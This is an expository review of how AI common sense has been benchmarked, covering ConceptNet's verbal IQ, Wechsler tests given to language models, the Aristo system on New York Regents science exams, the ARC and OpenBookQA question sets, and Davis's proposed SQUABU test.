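The work first appeared in 2013 as "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System". Computerworld's headline was that a top AI system was as smart as a four-year-old, and the Independent had a similar one. Physics Today's *Computer at MIT matches verbal reasoning ability of a 4-year-old* (2013) emphasized verbal reasoning, although Word Reasoning was one of the two subtests on which ConceptNet did worst. Live Science's *How Smart Is Advanced Artificial Intelligence?* was more careful and told parents that their preschooler might have better common sense.

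Davis rightly considers these headlines absurd, but the university contributed to them. UIC's own announcement, *Computer smart as a 4-year-old*, opened by calling ConceptNet about as smart as the average four-year-old. Further down, Sloan said that scores this uneven in a child "might be a symptom that something was wrong". UIC's *Artificial intelligence no match for 4-year-old* has nearly the same text under the opposite headline. The team later gave the paper its current, neutral title, and they warn in the abstract that the results do not show that ConceptNet has a four-year-old's verbal abilities. They offer the test as a way to compare AI systems.

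Mental age goes back to the first standardised intelligence test, the Binet-Simon scale. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* says it was a way to describe delays in a child's development. IQ was originally the ratio of mental age to actual age, multiplied by 100, so a system with a mental age of four would have an IQ of 80 at five and 57 at seven. ConceptNet's scores for those ages were 88 and 72 because a modern IQ measures how far someone is from the average for their age group. An IQ of 100 at age four therefore means that a child is average among four-year-olds.

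Davis goes further, writing that there is "no such thing as the mental age of an AI program", because its mix of abilities doesn't match that of any human who has ever existed. A four-year-old can make up stories, chat, invent words and learn language very fast, and ConceptNet could do none of these. A child's score on a short test is informative because children who define words well can usually do many other things. Those abilities develop together as children grow up, but they need not occur together in a program. In the 1960s, T. G. Evans wrote a program that solved visual puzzles about as well as pupils in the ninth to twelfth grades, and the reasoning in the headlines would have given it the mental age of a teenager.

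Davis concludes that it hardly matters to AI researchers which questions five-year-olds can answer and which take a twelve-year-old. That seems too strong, because he wants questions that are easy for people, and the way to know whether a question is easy is to try it on people. He is much less sure that pupils would do well on the high-school questions he proposed as a test for machines. Test norms can show how well they do without anyone assigning the program an age.

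### Wechsler tests and language models

A language model can take a verbal test without the Python code, since it reads the question and writes an answer. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave the adult Wechsler test, the WAIS-IV, to six models current in 2024, and clinical psychologists marked the answers. The models' verbal index scores, which are on the same scale as IQ, ranged from 114 to 145. On the picture-based part, five of the six scored below the first percentile.

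The six models' strengths on the verbal subtests were almost the reverse of ConceptNet's. On Comprehension, ConceptNet's weakest subtest, the models had scaled scores from 17 to 19, and four of them reached the maximum. Similarities, one of ConceptNet's strongest, was the lowest verbal subtest for every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model that scored 6 on Vocabulary and 19 on Information. When the researchers offered it five options, it picked the right definition for 95.7 per cent of 184 words, so its problem was probably writing definitions rather than knowing words.

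Four of the six models reached the maximum score, so the test cannot rank their successors. For newer models, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote their own test that goes beyond human limits, but its verbal part consists of word definitions and puzzles about balancing scales. It has nothing like the Comprehension questions, which are closest to common sense.

These scores also depend on which people the researchers compare the models with. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), a forerunner of this study, used the norms for people aged 25 to 29. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) make a modern version of Davis's objection. They argue that publishers calibrate a test on a particular population, so its scores may not mean the same thing outside it. To carry a test over to a new group, they say, it must have measurement invariance, which means that people or systems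 with the same ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Formally, *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*), where *X* is the answer to an item, *ξ* is the ability behind it, *y* is a given level of that ability and *g* is the group.

ConceptNet shows what breaking this condition might look like. A psychologist can leave out two of the five verbal subtests because children's scores on them tend to correlate. For ConceptNet, the choice of which to leave out moved the result from the 21st to the 79th percentile. One system isn't enough to establish this statistically. Sühr and colleagues' argument applies to the claim that a model has a verbal IQ of 145, but not to the finding that psychologists gave the language models nearly full marks for Comprehension. For a similar reason, Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) chose not to copy the Wechsler test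 when they designed picture tasks for models in *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?*.

Testers also assume that a person would answer much the same way tomorrow. Klein and Kovacs (2024) found in *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test* that the two chatbots beat about 95 per cent of people at vocabulary, but changed their answers to 42 per cent of the repeated questions.

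In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) returned to children's intelligence tests, but told the models what age to act. They wrote their own items in the style of the Wechsler test for schoolchildren, and the models answered them through a web browser. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 53 per cent of the available points when told to be seven and 52 per cent when told to be sixteen, with slightly lower scores for the ages in between. When it was given detailed limits on vocabulary, memory and reasoning steps, its scores rose with age, but only from 41 to 50 per cent.

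Their age-normed figures are harder to trust. Compared with seven-year-olds, GPT-5.4 had a verbal score 5.33 standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of 180. If scores follow a bell curve, about one child in twenty million would score that high, and no publisher norms a test on nearly that many children. The norm tables also come from a different test, so the figures assume that the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones.

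Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to be seven years old, got 12 per cent of the points on Comprehension and a verbal score equivalent to an IQ of 104, about average for that age. Told to be ten, it got 88 per cent and the equivalent of 167. Shen and colleagues don't explain the jump. One possible cause is the rule, borrowed from the Wechsler tests, that ends a subtest after a run of wrong answers. A few early mistakes in using the web page could have ended the subtest before the model reached most of the questions.

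## Elementary and middle-school science exams

People outside AI research write school science exams and real children take them, an advantage the exams share with the intelligence test that Ohlsson and colleagues used. The exams also avoid that test's worst drawback, because New York State publishes its old ones, known as the Regents exams, and anyone can see which questions a program got wrong.

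The Allen Institute for AI started Project Aristo in 2014 to build a program that could pass such exams. Clark and colleagues connect the project with the late Paul Allen's dream of a "Digital Aristotle", a storehouse of knowledge meant to advance AI. Aristo's first version scored well below 50 per cent on fourth-grade multiple-choice questions, for children aged nine or ten.

### Why exams, and which questions

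Aristo's leaders wanted a test whose questions range from very easy to very hard for a program. Clark (2015), in *Elementary School Science and Math Tests as a Driver for AI*, offered the exams to other researchers as a challenge for this reason. A simple search program can answer some of the questions, and the rest require increasing knowledge of the world, so a team can make progress without solving everything at once. Clark and Etzioni (2016), in *My Computer Is an Honor Student*, added that the variety of questions makes it hard to find one trick that answers them all. They also thought that researchers who write their own commonsense questions tend to build in their own idea of common sense.

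Davis had objected that exam writers leave out whatever every pupil already knows. Clark and Etzioni replied that pupils still need this knowledge to work out the answers. In one fourth-grade question, pupils choose which property a student can most likely identify by feeling smooth objects in a bag without looking: shape, colour, ability to reflect light or ability to conduct electricity. To choose shape, a child uses the knowledge that hands can feel shapes and that nobody can see colours without looking. The reply is fair, but the exam does not mark that knowledge separately, so a right answer is only indirect evidence of it.

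The team gave Aristo the questions exactly as the examiners wrote them, but the scores that made it known exclude questions with diagrams and questions that pupils answer in their own words. Clark and colleagues estimate that the remaining questions make up about 45 per cent of the fourth-grade exam, 25 per cent of the eighth-grade exam and 40 per cent of the twelfth-grade exam. In 2015 Clark had wanted to include diagrams, because so many exam questions have them and because reading them is a basic part of intelligence. Of 482 written-answer questions in 13 years of eighth-grade exams, all but 38 also had a diagram.

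Excluding questions that have diagrams or need written answers makes a large difference to the score. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Goes Up Against Fourth Graders on Science Tests* (2015), Aristo correctly answered about 75 per cent of the fourth-grade multiple-choice questions without diagrams and 45 per cent of those with diagrams. If every question counts equally and Aristo gets nothing for the written ones, its score on the whole exam is about 45 per cent, below the pass mark of 65.

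### Moving soil and a fox's fur

Two fourth-grade questions show what programs of that time could and couldn't do. The first is the erosion question that Davis cited, about the movement of soil by wind or water, with the options condensation, evaporation, erosion and friction.

Aristo's retrieval method runs four searches for this question, one for each option. It joins the question to the option and sends the result to a search engine, which looks through 280 gigabytes of web text and scores the best-matching sentence. The method then picks the option with the highest-scoring sentence. It should easily pick "erosion", because the web has so many definitions to match. The best sentence for "evaporation" may mention water, but it is unlikely to be about moving soil.

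The co-occurrence method never looks for a sentence that answers the question. It measures how much more often two words or short phrases, *x* and *y*, appear within ten words of each other than they would by chance:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / ( *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*) ) ]

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. Suppose "soil" appears in one stretch of text in 1,000 and "erosion" in one in 10,000. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in about one stretch in ten million. If they actually appear together in one in 100,000, the ratio is 100 and the pair scores about 4.6, the natural logarithm of that ratio. Unrelated words score about zero. The method averages the scores of all pairs between the question and each option, then picks the option with the highest average. "Soil" and "wind" both often appear near "erosion", so this method should get the question right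 too.

In the second question, the pupil has to choose whether growing thick fur as the season changes helps a fox hide from danger, attract a mate, find food or keep warm. Khot, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2015), in *Markov Logic Networks for Natural Language Question Answering*, tried to have a program work this out from rules it had extracted from science texts, such as the rule that growing thicker fur in winter helps some animals stay warm.

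In strict logic, the rule that some animals grow thicker fur in winter doesn't apply to the fox, because the question mentions only a change of season, though a person would apply it at once. The program also has to match "fox" with "some animals" and "thick fur" with "thicker fur". Khot and colleagues therefore gave the rules probabilities and let them apply when only part of the condition matched. Sometimes a program also has to chain two facts, for example that animals grow thick fur in winter and that thick fur keeps them warm.

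Retrieval probably has less trouble with the fox question. In 280 gigabytes of web text, there is likely to be a sentence about thick fur keeping some animal warm, and the search for "keep warm" would find it. The co-occurrence method would probably also choose the right option, since "fur" and "warm" often appear together, though many sentences also describe foxes hiding or looking for food. Either way, the program picks the right option without using the reason, relying instead on text where someone has already written the reason down or at least put its words close together.

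Whether a question needs inference depends partly on the material available to the program. *What's in an Explanation?* (Jansen, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2016) makes this point and compares a retrieval program with two programs that chain facts from tables, using 212 elementary questions. On 27 questions about definitions, retrieval got 63 per cent right when it searched the same tables, and the chaining programs got 59 and 63 per cent. On 30 questions about causes, retrieval got 40 per cent and the chaining programs got 60 and 53 per cent. The groups are small, but the pattern fits the soil and fox examples. The researchers classed 77 per cent of a larger set of 432 questions as needing complex inference.

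Aristo could make simple inferences. It correctly answered that a rabbit's fur is thickest in winter by combining a study guide passage about bears growing thicker pelts in winter with a stored fact that rabbits are mammals. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that dolphins, which are also mammals, grow thicker fur in winter.

Word association fails more visibly on a question that begins "Fourth graders" and asks whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass is the best surface for a roller-skating race. "Sand" is associated with "surface", "grass" with "race", and "gravel" with "graders", which are also machines that level roads. A child who has tried to skate on a lawn would not make these mistakes.

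### How Aristo went from 63 to 91.6 per cent

The rule-based method did not beat plain retrieval, but the Aristo team did better by combining methods. *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2016) reports a score of 71.3 per cent on six years of fourth-grade Regents questions that the system had not seen, 23.8 points higher than the rule-based method.

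The next table compares the 2015–16 scores with those of 2019. All of them are for multiple-choice questions without diagrams.

| Regents exam | Share of the exam's questions covered | Aristo, 2015–16 | Aristo, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth grade | about 45% | 75% | 92.8% (2017–19 exams) |
| Eighth grade | about 25% | 63% | 91.6% |
| Twelfth grade | about 40% | 41% | over 83% |

The 2019 paper by Clark and colleagues describes a rise from 59.3 per cent in 2016. That was the best result in a contest using eighth-grade questions the institute had compiled for it, so it isn't a Regents score. Aristo's own 63 per cent is the better starting point.

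Most of the improvement came from language models. By 2019 Aristo combined the votes of eight question-answering programs, or solvers. The two strongest used BERT, a language model from Google, and RoBERTa, a successor trained on much more text. For each answer option, these solvers still retrieved relevant sentences, but they now gave them to the model, followed by the question and the option. The model scored each option, and the solver converted the four scores into probabilities and chose the most probable answer. The team trained the models first on a large set of general reading-comprehension questions and then on science questions.

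Aristo answered 109 of the 119 questions in the eighth-grade test set correctly. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about five points either way. But Aristo also averaged 93.3 per cent on the eighth-grade exams from 2017, 2018 and 2019, which did not exist when the project began. This is good evidence that it hadn't simply adapted to its practice questions.

Clark and colleagues also trained a model to answer from the options alone. It got 38 per cent right, more than the 25 per cent expected from guessing but far below the score with the questions included. In another check, they doubled the number of options to eight, adding wrong answers that fooled Aristo, and retrained it. Its scores fell by about 10 per cent.

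The "A" in the paper's title comes from the state's scale, on which 65 per cent meets the standard and more than 85 per cent meets it with distinction. The state computes that score from the whole exam and lab work, weighted roughly 60 to 40. Aristo did no lab work, and it scored 91.6 per cent on only a quarter of the eighth-grade exam's questions, which is about 23 per cent of the whole exam. Clark and colleagues call the comparison loose and describe the result as mastery of this type of question only.

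### Aristo's mistakes

The team examined 30 of Aristo's 248 errors on its development questions. In 17 cases, none of the retrieved sentences supported the right answer. Aristo chose a wrong answer despite having good evidence for the right one in only four cases. In one of these, it had a sentence about measuring the distance to the stars in light-years but chose astronomical units, which people use within the solar system.

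Some errors involved things children learn through play. Asked which of four objects would most likely float, Aristo chose a hard rubber ball over a table tennis ball. It had found a sentence in which someone guessed that a rubber ball "would maybe float up". It scored each option separately, so it couldn't compare how likely they were to float. It also answered that the Moon takes about 365 days to go round the Earth, although it had several sentences giving the figure as 27.3 days, because it didn't treat 27.3 as "about 30".

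The researchers then tested Aristo on small skills that it had not been specifically trained on. It handled negation well, correctly answering 94 per cent of made-up questions such as which of four people is not tall. It had more difficulty reversing its answer when a question changed from "more" to "less", getting both versions right 67.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Clark and colleagues take these results as evidence of some form of reasoning, which seems fair for negation in particular.

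Aristo did badly on a counting task from Weston and colleagues' simulated stories. In one example, Daniel picks up a football, drops it and then gets some milk, and the question is how many objects he is holding. The answer is one. Aristo scored 6 per cent on the task, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because it often answered "three", which was rarely right. After training on these tests it could do almost all of them perfectly, so the failure was not a permanent limit of the model. But its score of over 90 per cent in eighth-grade science had not revealed this weakness in simple counting.

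### The ARC Challenge set

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) created the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, to keep easy questions from dominating the score. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) gathered 7,787 multiple-choice questions without diagrams from school tests for grades three to nine. They ran a retrieval program and a co-occurrence program on every question. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy set.

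The Easy set includes a question about which property of air a barometer measures. The web text had several sentences saying that barometers measure air pressure, and "barometer" and "pressure" appeared together unusually often. The Challenge set includes a question about which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, or how shiny the mineral is. No sentence in the text said that people can see luster by looking, and "mineral" often appeared with the wrong answers "mass" and "hardness".

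The filter selected questions that were also hard for other systems of the time. None of the systems that Clark and colleagues tested did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge set, where the best scored 27.11 per cent. Most of the same systems scored between 50 and 65 per cent on the Easy set.

The filter guarantees only that two specific programs gave wrong answers when searching one collection of text. When the researchers ran the retrieval method on a new collection of 14 million science sentences, its Challenge score rose from about 1 per cent to 20 per cent. That is still no better than guessing, but the near-zero score was clearly a product of the filter. Clark and colleagues point out that the other systems' poor results are also less independent than they look, because nearly all of those systems began with a similar search.

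The filter doesn't guarantee that the answers are missing from the text either. The researchers estimate that the new collection contains knowledge relevant to about 95 per cent of the Challenge questions, often spread over several sentences. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, likewise found that simple searches return irrelevant sentences even though the collection often has enough text to support the answer. A better search program, or a language model trained on the text, could answer many of these questions with fairly little reasoning.

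The Easy set probably also contains many hard questions that a program answered correctly by luck. If a question is beyond both programs and each picks one of four options at random, the chance that at least one is right is 7 in 16, or 44 per cent, which puts the question in the Easy set. The Challenge set will tend to include questions with a mistake in the answer key, since a program that picks the correct option is marked wrong.

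The Challenge questions were hard for the two programs used to select them, but they are not clearly harder for children than the Easy questions. Eighth-grade questions make up 41.4 per cent of the Challenge set and 41.2 per cent of the Easy set, and the proportions for other grades are also similar. One of the questions asks where a sidewalk will feel hottest on a warm, clear day: under a picnic table, in direct sunlight, under a puddle or in the shade. Most children know the answer from walking barefoot. Although it comes from a science exam, it is an everyday-experience question as this report uses the term, and a total score combines it with questions on the genetics of pea plants.

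### OpenBookQA and the suit of armor

A later question set from the same institute is meant to separate taught from untaught knowledge. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, modelled it on open-book exams, in which pupils may consult their notes. The "book" is a list of 1,326 elementary science facts, such as that metals conduct electricity. To apply that fact to a suit of armor, the pupil also has to know that armor is metal, which isn't in the book. In one question from the set, the pupil chooses which of four things would let the most heat through: a new pair of jeans, a steel spoon in a cafeteria (the correct answer), a cotton hat or some cotton candy.

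The 5,957 questions came from online workers, who followed these steps:

1. The worker saw a science fact from the book and thought of an everyday fact to combine with it.
2. The worker turned the combination into a question with one right and three wrong options.
3. A retrieval program and a word-association program tried to answer it. If either succeeded, the worker had to revise the question.
4. Five other workers answered it, and the researchers kept it only if at least four got it right.

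The researchers also shuffled the options, since the right answer had been the first one in 69 per cent of the questions.

Giving a system the missing facts shows how much each one helps and whether the system can combine them, which an exam score can't do. Accuracy rose by only about 5 points with the science fact supplied, and reached 76 per cent with the worker's everyday fact supplied as well. Systems of 2018 therefore seem to have lacked the everyday facts more than the science facts, and they often failed to combine the two even when given both.

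The questions only partly separate science facts from everyday knowledge. Mihaylov and colleagues examined 100 questions and found that 21 didn't need the science fact. One of these, based on the fact that clouds produce rain, asks what clouds are like on a rainy day, and anyone who has seen rain clouds can answer "gray". The second facts are also unreliable, since workers often wrote down too little, too much or something only distantly related. A child is more likely to learn some of them, such as that Japan is often hit by earthquakes, at school than from experience.

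Some questions also contained clues to their answers. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* lists 172 test questions, out of 500, that four simple trained models all answered correctly without outside knowledge. One of the four did not use the question text. In one example, the answer choices for what magma contains are particles of iron, loads of leaves, soda and Silly Putty.

The human baseline of about 92 per cent is probably somewhat too high. The researchers calculated it from the same five answers per question that they used to decide which questions to keep, so no surviving question can score below 80 per cent. They acknowledged the reuse and argued that with so many answers the average must be close to the truth, but this holds only if the questions were not selected by those answers. If people had an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, the selection rule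 would remove about a quarter of the questions, close to the 27 per cent the researchers actually removed, and the rest would still appear to have a human score of 89 per cent. Testing a new group of people on the remaining questions would have shown whether the baseline was too high.

### Exams and the models of 2025 and 2026

The ARC Challenge is saturated for leading models. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had answered 96.3 per cent of the questions correctly, which leaves about 43 errors in a test set of 1,172. A few of those may be due to faults in the answer key. Passing an eighth-grade multiple-choice science test is no longer notable for a model released in 2025 or 2026.

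ARC is still useful for comparing smaller models. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses the Challenge set for this, including a machine-translated Italian version, and describes it as a test of commonsense and scientific reasoning. It does test both, so a higher score doesn't show which kind of reasoning made the difference. The questions have also been online for years. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) audited benchmarks including ARC and OpenBookQA in *BenchMarker* and found that models tend to score higher on questions that appear on the web.

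*Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?* (2021) presents a harder version of ARC without answer options. Systems answer its 1,397 test questions in their own words. This rules out answering by elimination, but marking the answers is a problem, as it was for the *Highlights* questions.

The full original exams would also be a harder test for current models. Many chatbots now accept pictures and write long answers, so there is no longer a technical reason to leave out the questions with diagrams or written answers, which make up about three quarters of the eighth-grade exam.

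## Facts too obvious to be taught

Even the complete New York exams, with their diagrams and written answers, would leave out what every pupil already knows. In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a position paper he first circulated in 2014, Davis (2018) gave this as the main reason not to measure AI by school tests. He called the missing part science that "any fool knows". The omission does little harm when testing people, because anyone who can explain friction also knows that a watermelon won't fit into a sandwich bag. A program might explain friction correctly but fail a question about the watermelon.

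More advanced science has the same problem. A chemistry textbook doesn't explain that you can pour liquid from a test tube into a beaker, or that the liquid spills if you hold the tube upside down over the table. But nobody can follow an experiment without knowing these things. Davis imagined a program that could manipulate the equations of general relativity but had no knowledge of how things work in an ordinary room.

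### How much everyday knowledge the exams contain

Davis went through a practice paper for the SAT physics test, which American students took when applying to college. He found that eight of its 75 questions drew on knowledge of the real world, mostly in very minor ways. In the richest by far, a passenger on a plane with its window shades down hangs a ring from a chain and sees it point straight at the floor. The student has to say whether the plane could be standing still, cruising or changing speed, which requires knowing, among other things, how the floor of a plane lies in relation to its wings.

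Davis thought better of the fourth-grade Regents exam, where practically every question involves the real world, and he saw some value in its biology questions. But only 13 of the 45 questions on the 2014 exam were about physics, and he found them arbitrary and prone to error. A question from 2011 asks why a bicycle goes faster on a smooth road than on a rough one, and the official answer is that the smooth road has less friction. Davis pointed out that a wheel rolls and doesn't slide, so once the tyre grips, extra friction should hardly matter. Bumping up and down is probably what slows the rider, so a pupil or program that knew more physics would lose the mark.

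Another question gives the noon temperatures on four Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees and asks for the fifth. A program that just continues the series answers 54 and gets the mark. It is much harder to write a program that recognises the question as nonsense. He also noticed that the fourth-grade exam uses very similar questions from year to year, which makes Aristo's high score on later exams a little less impressive.

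### The reply from Aristo's researchers

Clark and Etzioni answered in the spring 2016 issue of *AI Magazine* (Vol. 37, No. 1), which also printed Davis's proposal for a better test. They conceded that no exam is likely to ask whether you can fold a watermelon to get it into a bag. To show that exams still require such knowledge, they gave the question about the bag of smooth objects and several others. In one, a student puts one plant near a sunny window and an identical plant in a dark room, and the test-taker has to say what the experiment tests. To answer "light", the test-taker has to know that a dark room has no light and, even more basically, that a plant put near a window is then near the window.

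Davis had already called this the kind of problem he was looking for, so the two sides agree about what a good question looks like. They disagree about how common such questions are and whether a program has to answer them the way a child would. The roller-skating question best illustrates the second disagreement. Clark and Etzioni held that answering it reliably requires knowing that people skate on a surface, that smooth surfaces are best and that blacktop is smooth. Davis suspected that children simply remember skating, and that a program could do something similar by counting how often web pages mention skate races on each surface. If he is right, the knowledge a person needs to answer a question tells us little about what a program used to answer it.

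This can be settled by checking whether a program that does well on the exam also knows obvious facts. Aristo, which scored over 90 per cent in eighth-grade science, picked a hard rubber ball over a table tennis ball as more likely to float. Macaw, a later program from the same institute, is a better case because its developers tried some of Davis's own questions on it. *General-Purpose Question-Answering with Macaw* (Tafjord and Clark, 2021) describes how they trained it on several question sets, ending with ARC's science questions. It answered about 91 per cent of ARC's Easy development questions and 77 per cent of the Challenge ones. Tafjord and Clark then put together 300 questions to try to make it fail. They wrote most of them from scratch but took a handful from Davis and from Marcus and Davis. They called these borrowed questions "excellent", although Clark had co-written the reply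 to Davis.

When the question-answering model Macaw was told that Sally's favourite cow died yesterday and asked when the cow would be alive again, it answered "in a few days". It also answered that a glass dropped on a bed of feathers would shatter. A child who did as well as Macaw on science questions would not make either mistake.

This is good evidence for Davis, though weaker than it looks. His version of the cow question offered "never" as an option. Tafjord and Clark offered no options, and their wording implies that the cow will come back. Macaw usually answered as if false assumptions were true, even giving Mark Zuckerberg's age when he founded Google as 17, so the mistake may have had more to do with the form of the question than with Macaw's knowledge of cows. Macaw also answered correctly that cheese won't melt in a fridge.

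Davis makes the stronger case on whether an exam score can stand in for everyday knowledge, but his own questions support Clark and Etzioni's warning about authors' biases. He appended a collection of easy questions to his position paper, and many are about containers because he had spent years working on how to reason about them. He gave astronomy a lot of space partly because he likes it, and left out electric circuits because he finds them boring. He offered the collection only as a set of examples, and he was unusually frank about his preferences, which most authors don't list.

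### A test for ten-year-olds

Davis named his proposed test SQUABU, for "Science QUestions Appraising Basic Understanding". SQUABU-Basic covers facts about the natural world that any ten-year-old in a developed country should know but that schools don't explicitly teach. He wrote 20 sample questions by hand, 15 multiple-choice and five yes-or-no.

He thought real tasks, such as controlling a robot, would in many ways make better benchmarks. But common sense is only a small part of such a task, and probably the part with the least short-term benefit, so he expected researchers to work on the other parts instead, which they can't do with a narrow test. He also wanted the difficulty to come as much as possible from common sense rather than from complicated language or pictures. Programs didn't have to reproduce people's typical mistakes about physics.

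The questions had to avoid tasks that programs could already do in 2015, such as defining jargon, sorting things into categories ("Which organ does a squirrel not have?") and putting numbers into a standard formula. Davis described eight kinds of question that he expected to be hard for programs. Seven are listed below, followed by the eighth, impossible scenarios.

Researchers already had good formal methods for reasoning about time, but large collections of facts such as ConceptNet dealt with it unsystematically. One question is about Malcolm Harrison, a farmer in Virginia who died more than 200 years ago and had a dozen horses. Are the horses all dead, mostly dead, mostly alive or all alive? A program can look up how long horses live, but it also needs the facts that a lifespan runs from birth to death and that a man can own a horse only while both are alive. Any horse Harrison owned would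 be over 200 years old by now, so they are all dead.

Some commonsense questions involve a sequence of unstated length. For example, Mary has a canary named Paul. Did Paul have any ancestors who were alive in 1750? Nobody knows how many generations back that is, but the answer is yes. Every canary hatched from an egg that a living mother laid, so the line of mothers has no gaps and must have had a living member in 1750. Similarly, if Tim keeps putting stones into a pail, the pail will eventually be full, whatever its size.

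One question about cause and effect involves two books that are identical except that one has a white cover and the other a black one. The options for what happens when you tear a page out of the white book include the same page falling out of the black book and the page growing back. The correct answer is "none of the above". People know that tearing a page out of one book doesn't affect another, so they rarely write it down.

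In one commonsense question, Ed's mother was in Los Angeles and his father was in Boston on the day Ed was born, and the task is to name the city where he was born. In another, Joanne pushes a pin through a stick of cheese and pulls it out, and the task is to say whether the cheese gets shorter.

George has spilled bleach into a glass of milk. Can he safely drink the milk if he is careful to leave the bleach behind? To answer no, a program has to combine several facts: bleach is poisonous, diluting a poison doesn't make it safe, milk and bleach are both liquids, and mixed liquids are hard to separate. Each fact is easy to find, but they probably don't all appear on the same page.

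Two of the questions about the human body are how long it takes to get over a cold and how long it takes to grow a new finger after cutting one off. Both have the same four options, from a few minutes to never. Davis admits that people have an unfair advantage on questions like these.

*Sets of objects.* Programs could reason about three peanuts more easily than about "a few". In one pair of questions, Joe shakes a tightly closed jar and puts it back on the table. The peanuts start out inside the jar in one question and on the table in the other. A program that relies on the words "jar", "shake" and "peanuts" will probably give the same answer to both.

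The 30 questions in the high-school version test whether a program can combine formal science with everyday observation. Some concern an experiment in which oxygen from a heated test tube bubbles through water and collects in an upside-down beaker. What would happen if the beaker had a hole in its base? The water would run out and air would come in. What if all the glassware were stainless steel? The chemistry would be the same, but nobody could see the gas to measure it. A student who knew the equation for the reaction would still need common sense to answer either question.

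### Why some scenarios have to be pointless

If something is obviously impossible for no interesting reason, probably nobody has written that it is. This is why Davis liked to ask whether you can fold a watermelon, or whether a female eagle and a male alligator could have a baby. He also saw that a program might learn to answer "impossible" to any strange question.

The possible scenarios in a test have to be as unlikely to appear in text as the impossible ones. Adding ordinary scenarios, such as putting a tomato in a salad, would stop a program that always answers "impossible", but not one that searches the web for each scenario and answers "impossible" when it finds nothing. On a test with ten impossible scenarios and ten ordinary ones, the search program would get about 20 out of 20, because the web mentions tomatoes in salads but not folded watermelons. If the ten ordinary scenarios were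 replaced with possible but pointless ones, such as putting a tomato on top of a watermelon, the search would find nothing for those either, and the program would get about ten, no better than always answering "impossible".

Davis's own samples don't quite follow his rule. Of the five yes-or-no questions, only the one about the tomato on top of the watermelon is answered "yes", so a program that always says "no" would score 80 per cent. The samples were only illustrations, and a finished test could easily fix this. The collection in the Davis position paper does better by asking several questions about one situation. Will a big watermelon fit into a small sandwich bag? (No.) Will it fit if you fold it? (No.) Could you cut off a piece that fits? (Yes.) Could you fit all the pieces in? (No.) Can you put the bag next to the watermelon? (Yes.) To answer these, a program has to keep track of what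 changed.

### Reporting bias and books for small children

People tend to leave out what is obvious, a habit researchers call reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), which studies this bias in data that pairs images with text, repeats a standard example: the phrase "people murder" is more common than "people breathe". A program that estimated how often things happen from how often they are mentioned would rank murder as more common than breathing. Similarly, Romero and Razniewski (2022), in *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?*, counted 238 literal mentions of cold fires in the English Wikipedia and 173 of hot ones.

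Researchers reasoned that people who write for small children can't assume their readers know as much, so they have to spell more out. They collected 496 books for children aged one to six and counted how often these books and other texts stated any of 4,245 simple facts that people had listed about 638 things, such as that an alligator is long and green. Ordinary web text had about one such fact per hundred sentences, and the children's books had about three. The difference was larger per word, at five times as many, because the children's books have shorter sentences.

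The collection of books for older children, around 12 to 14, had just over one fact per hundred sentences, almost the same rate as the web. It consists of 108 books, such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books, so the low rate may be partly due to when they were written. It still fits the idea that authors stop explaining the obvious once their readers are old enough.

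Romero and Razniewski then trained Google's BERT further on the books for small children and had it fill in blanks in simple factual sentences. On one set of sentences, its first guess was right 10.6 per cent of the time, up from 9.1 per cent, and on another 37.4 per cent, up from 32.7. On sentences from the project behind ConceptNet it got slightly worse. They call the overall gains modest. Before the extra training, BERT completed "Bears ..." with "Club", "Town" and fragments of words. Afterwards it offered "bite", "eat", "walk" and "sleep", but also "sing", "dance" and "kiss". Picture books state more obvious facts, but they also contain many animals that behave like people.

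The study covers only the properties of things, which are one part of SQUABU's questions. Counts of how often books describe alligators as green don't show whether any book states that dead cows stay dead.

Reporting bias is a serious problem for a program that looks for a sentence stating the answer, but less so for a language model, which can learn a fact from text that implies it. Hardly anyone writes that dead animals don't come back, but plenty of people write about burying a dog or still missing it years later, which wouldn't make sense if dogs came back after a few days. Romero and Razniewski make a related point about stores of facts, which often contain the right statements but rank them badly. One has 2,800 statements about elephants, and it is hard to put the basic ones first.

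### How Davis's forecasts held up

In 2015, Davis was "quite confident" that AI systems would easily solve at most a few of his questions. He also wrote that he would not be very surprised if programs could solve problems like the one about Harrison's horses by 2025.

Nobody seems to have published a run of the whole SQUABU test on any system. Davis's web page of his own experiments, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, goes up to July 2025 and includes tests of several language models but no run of SQUABU. The existing evidence is scattered and covers only a few of the questions and others like them.

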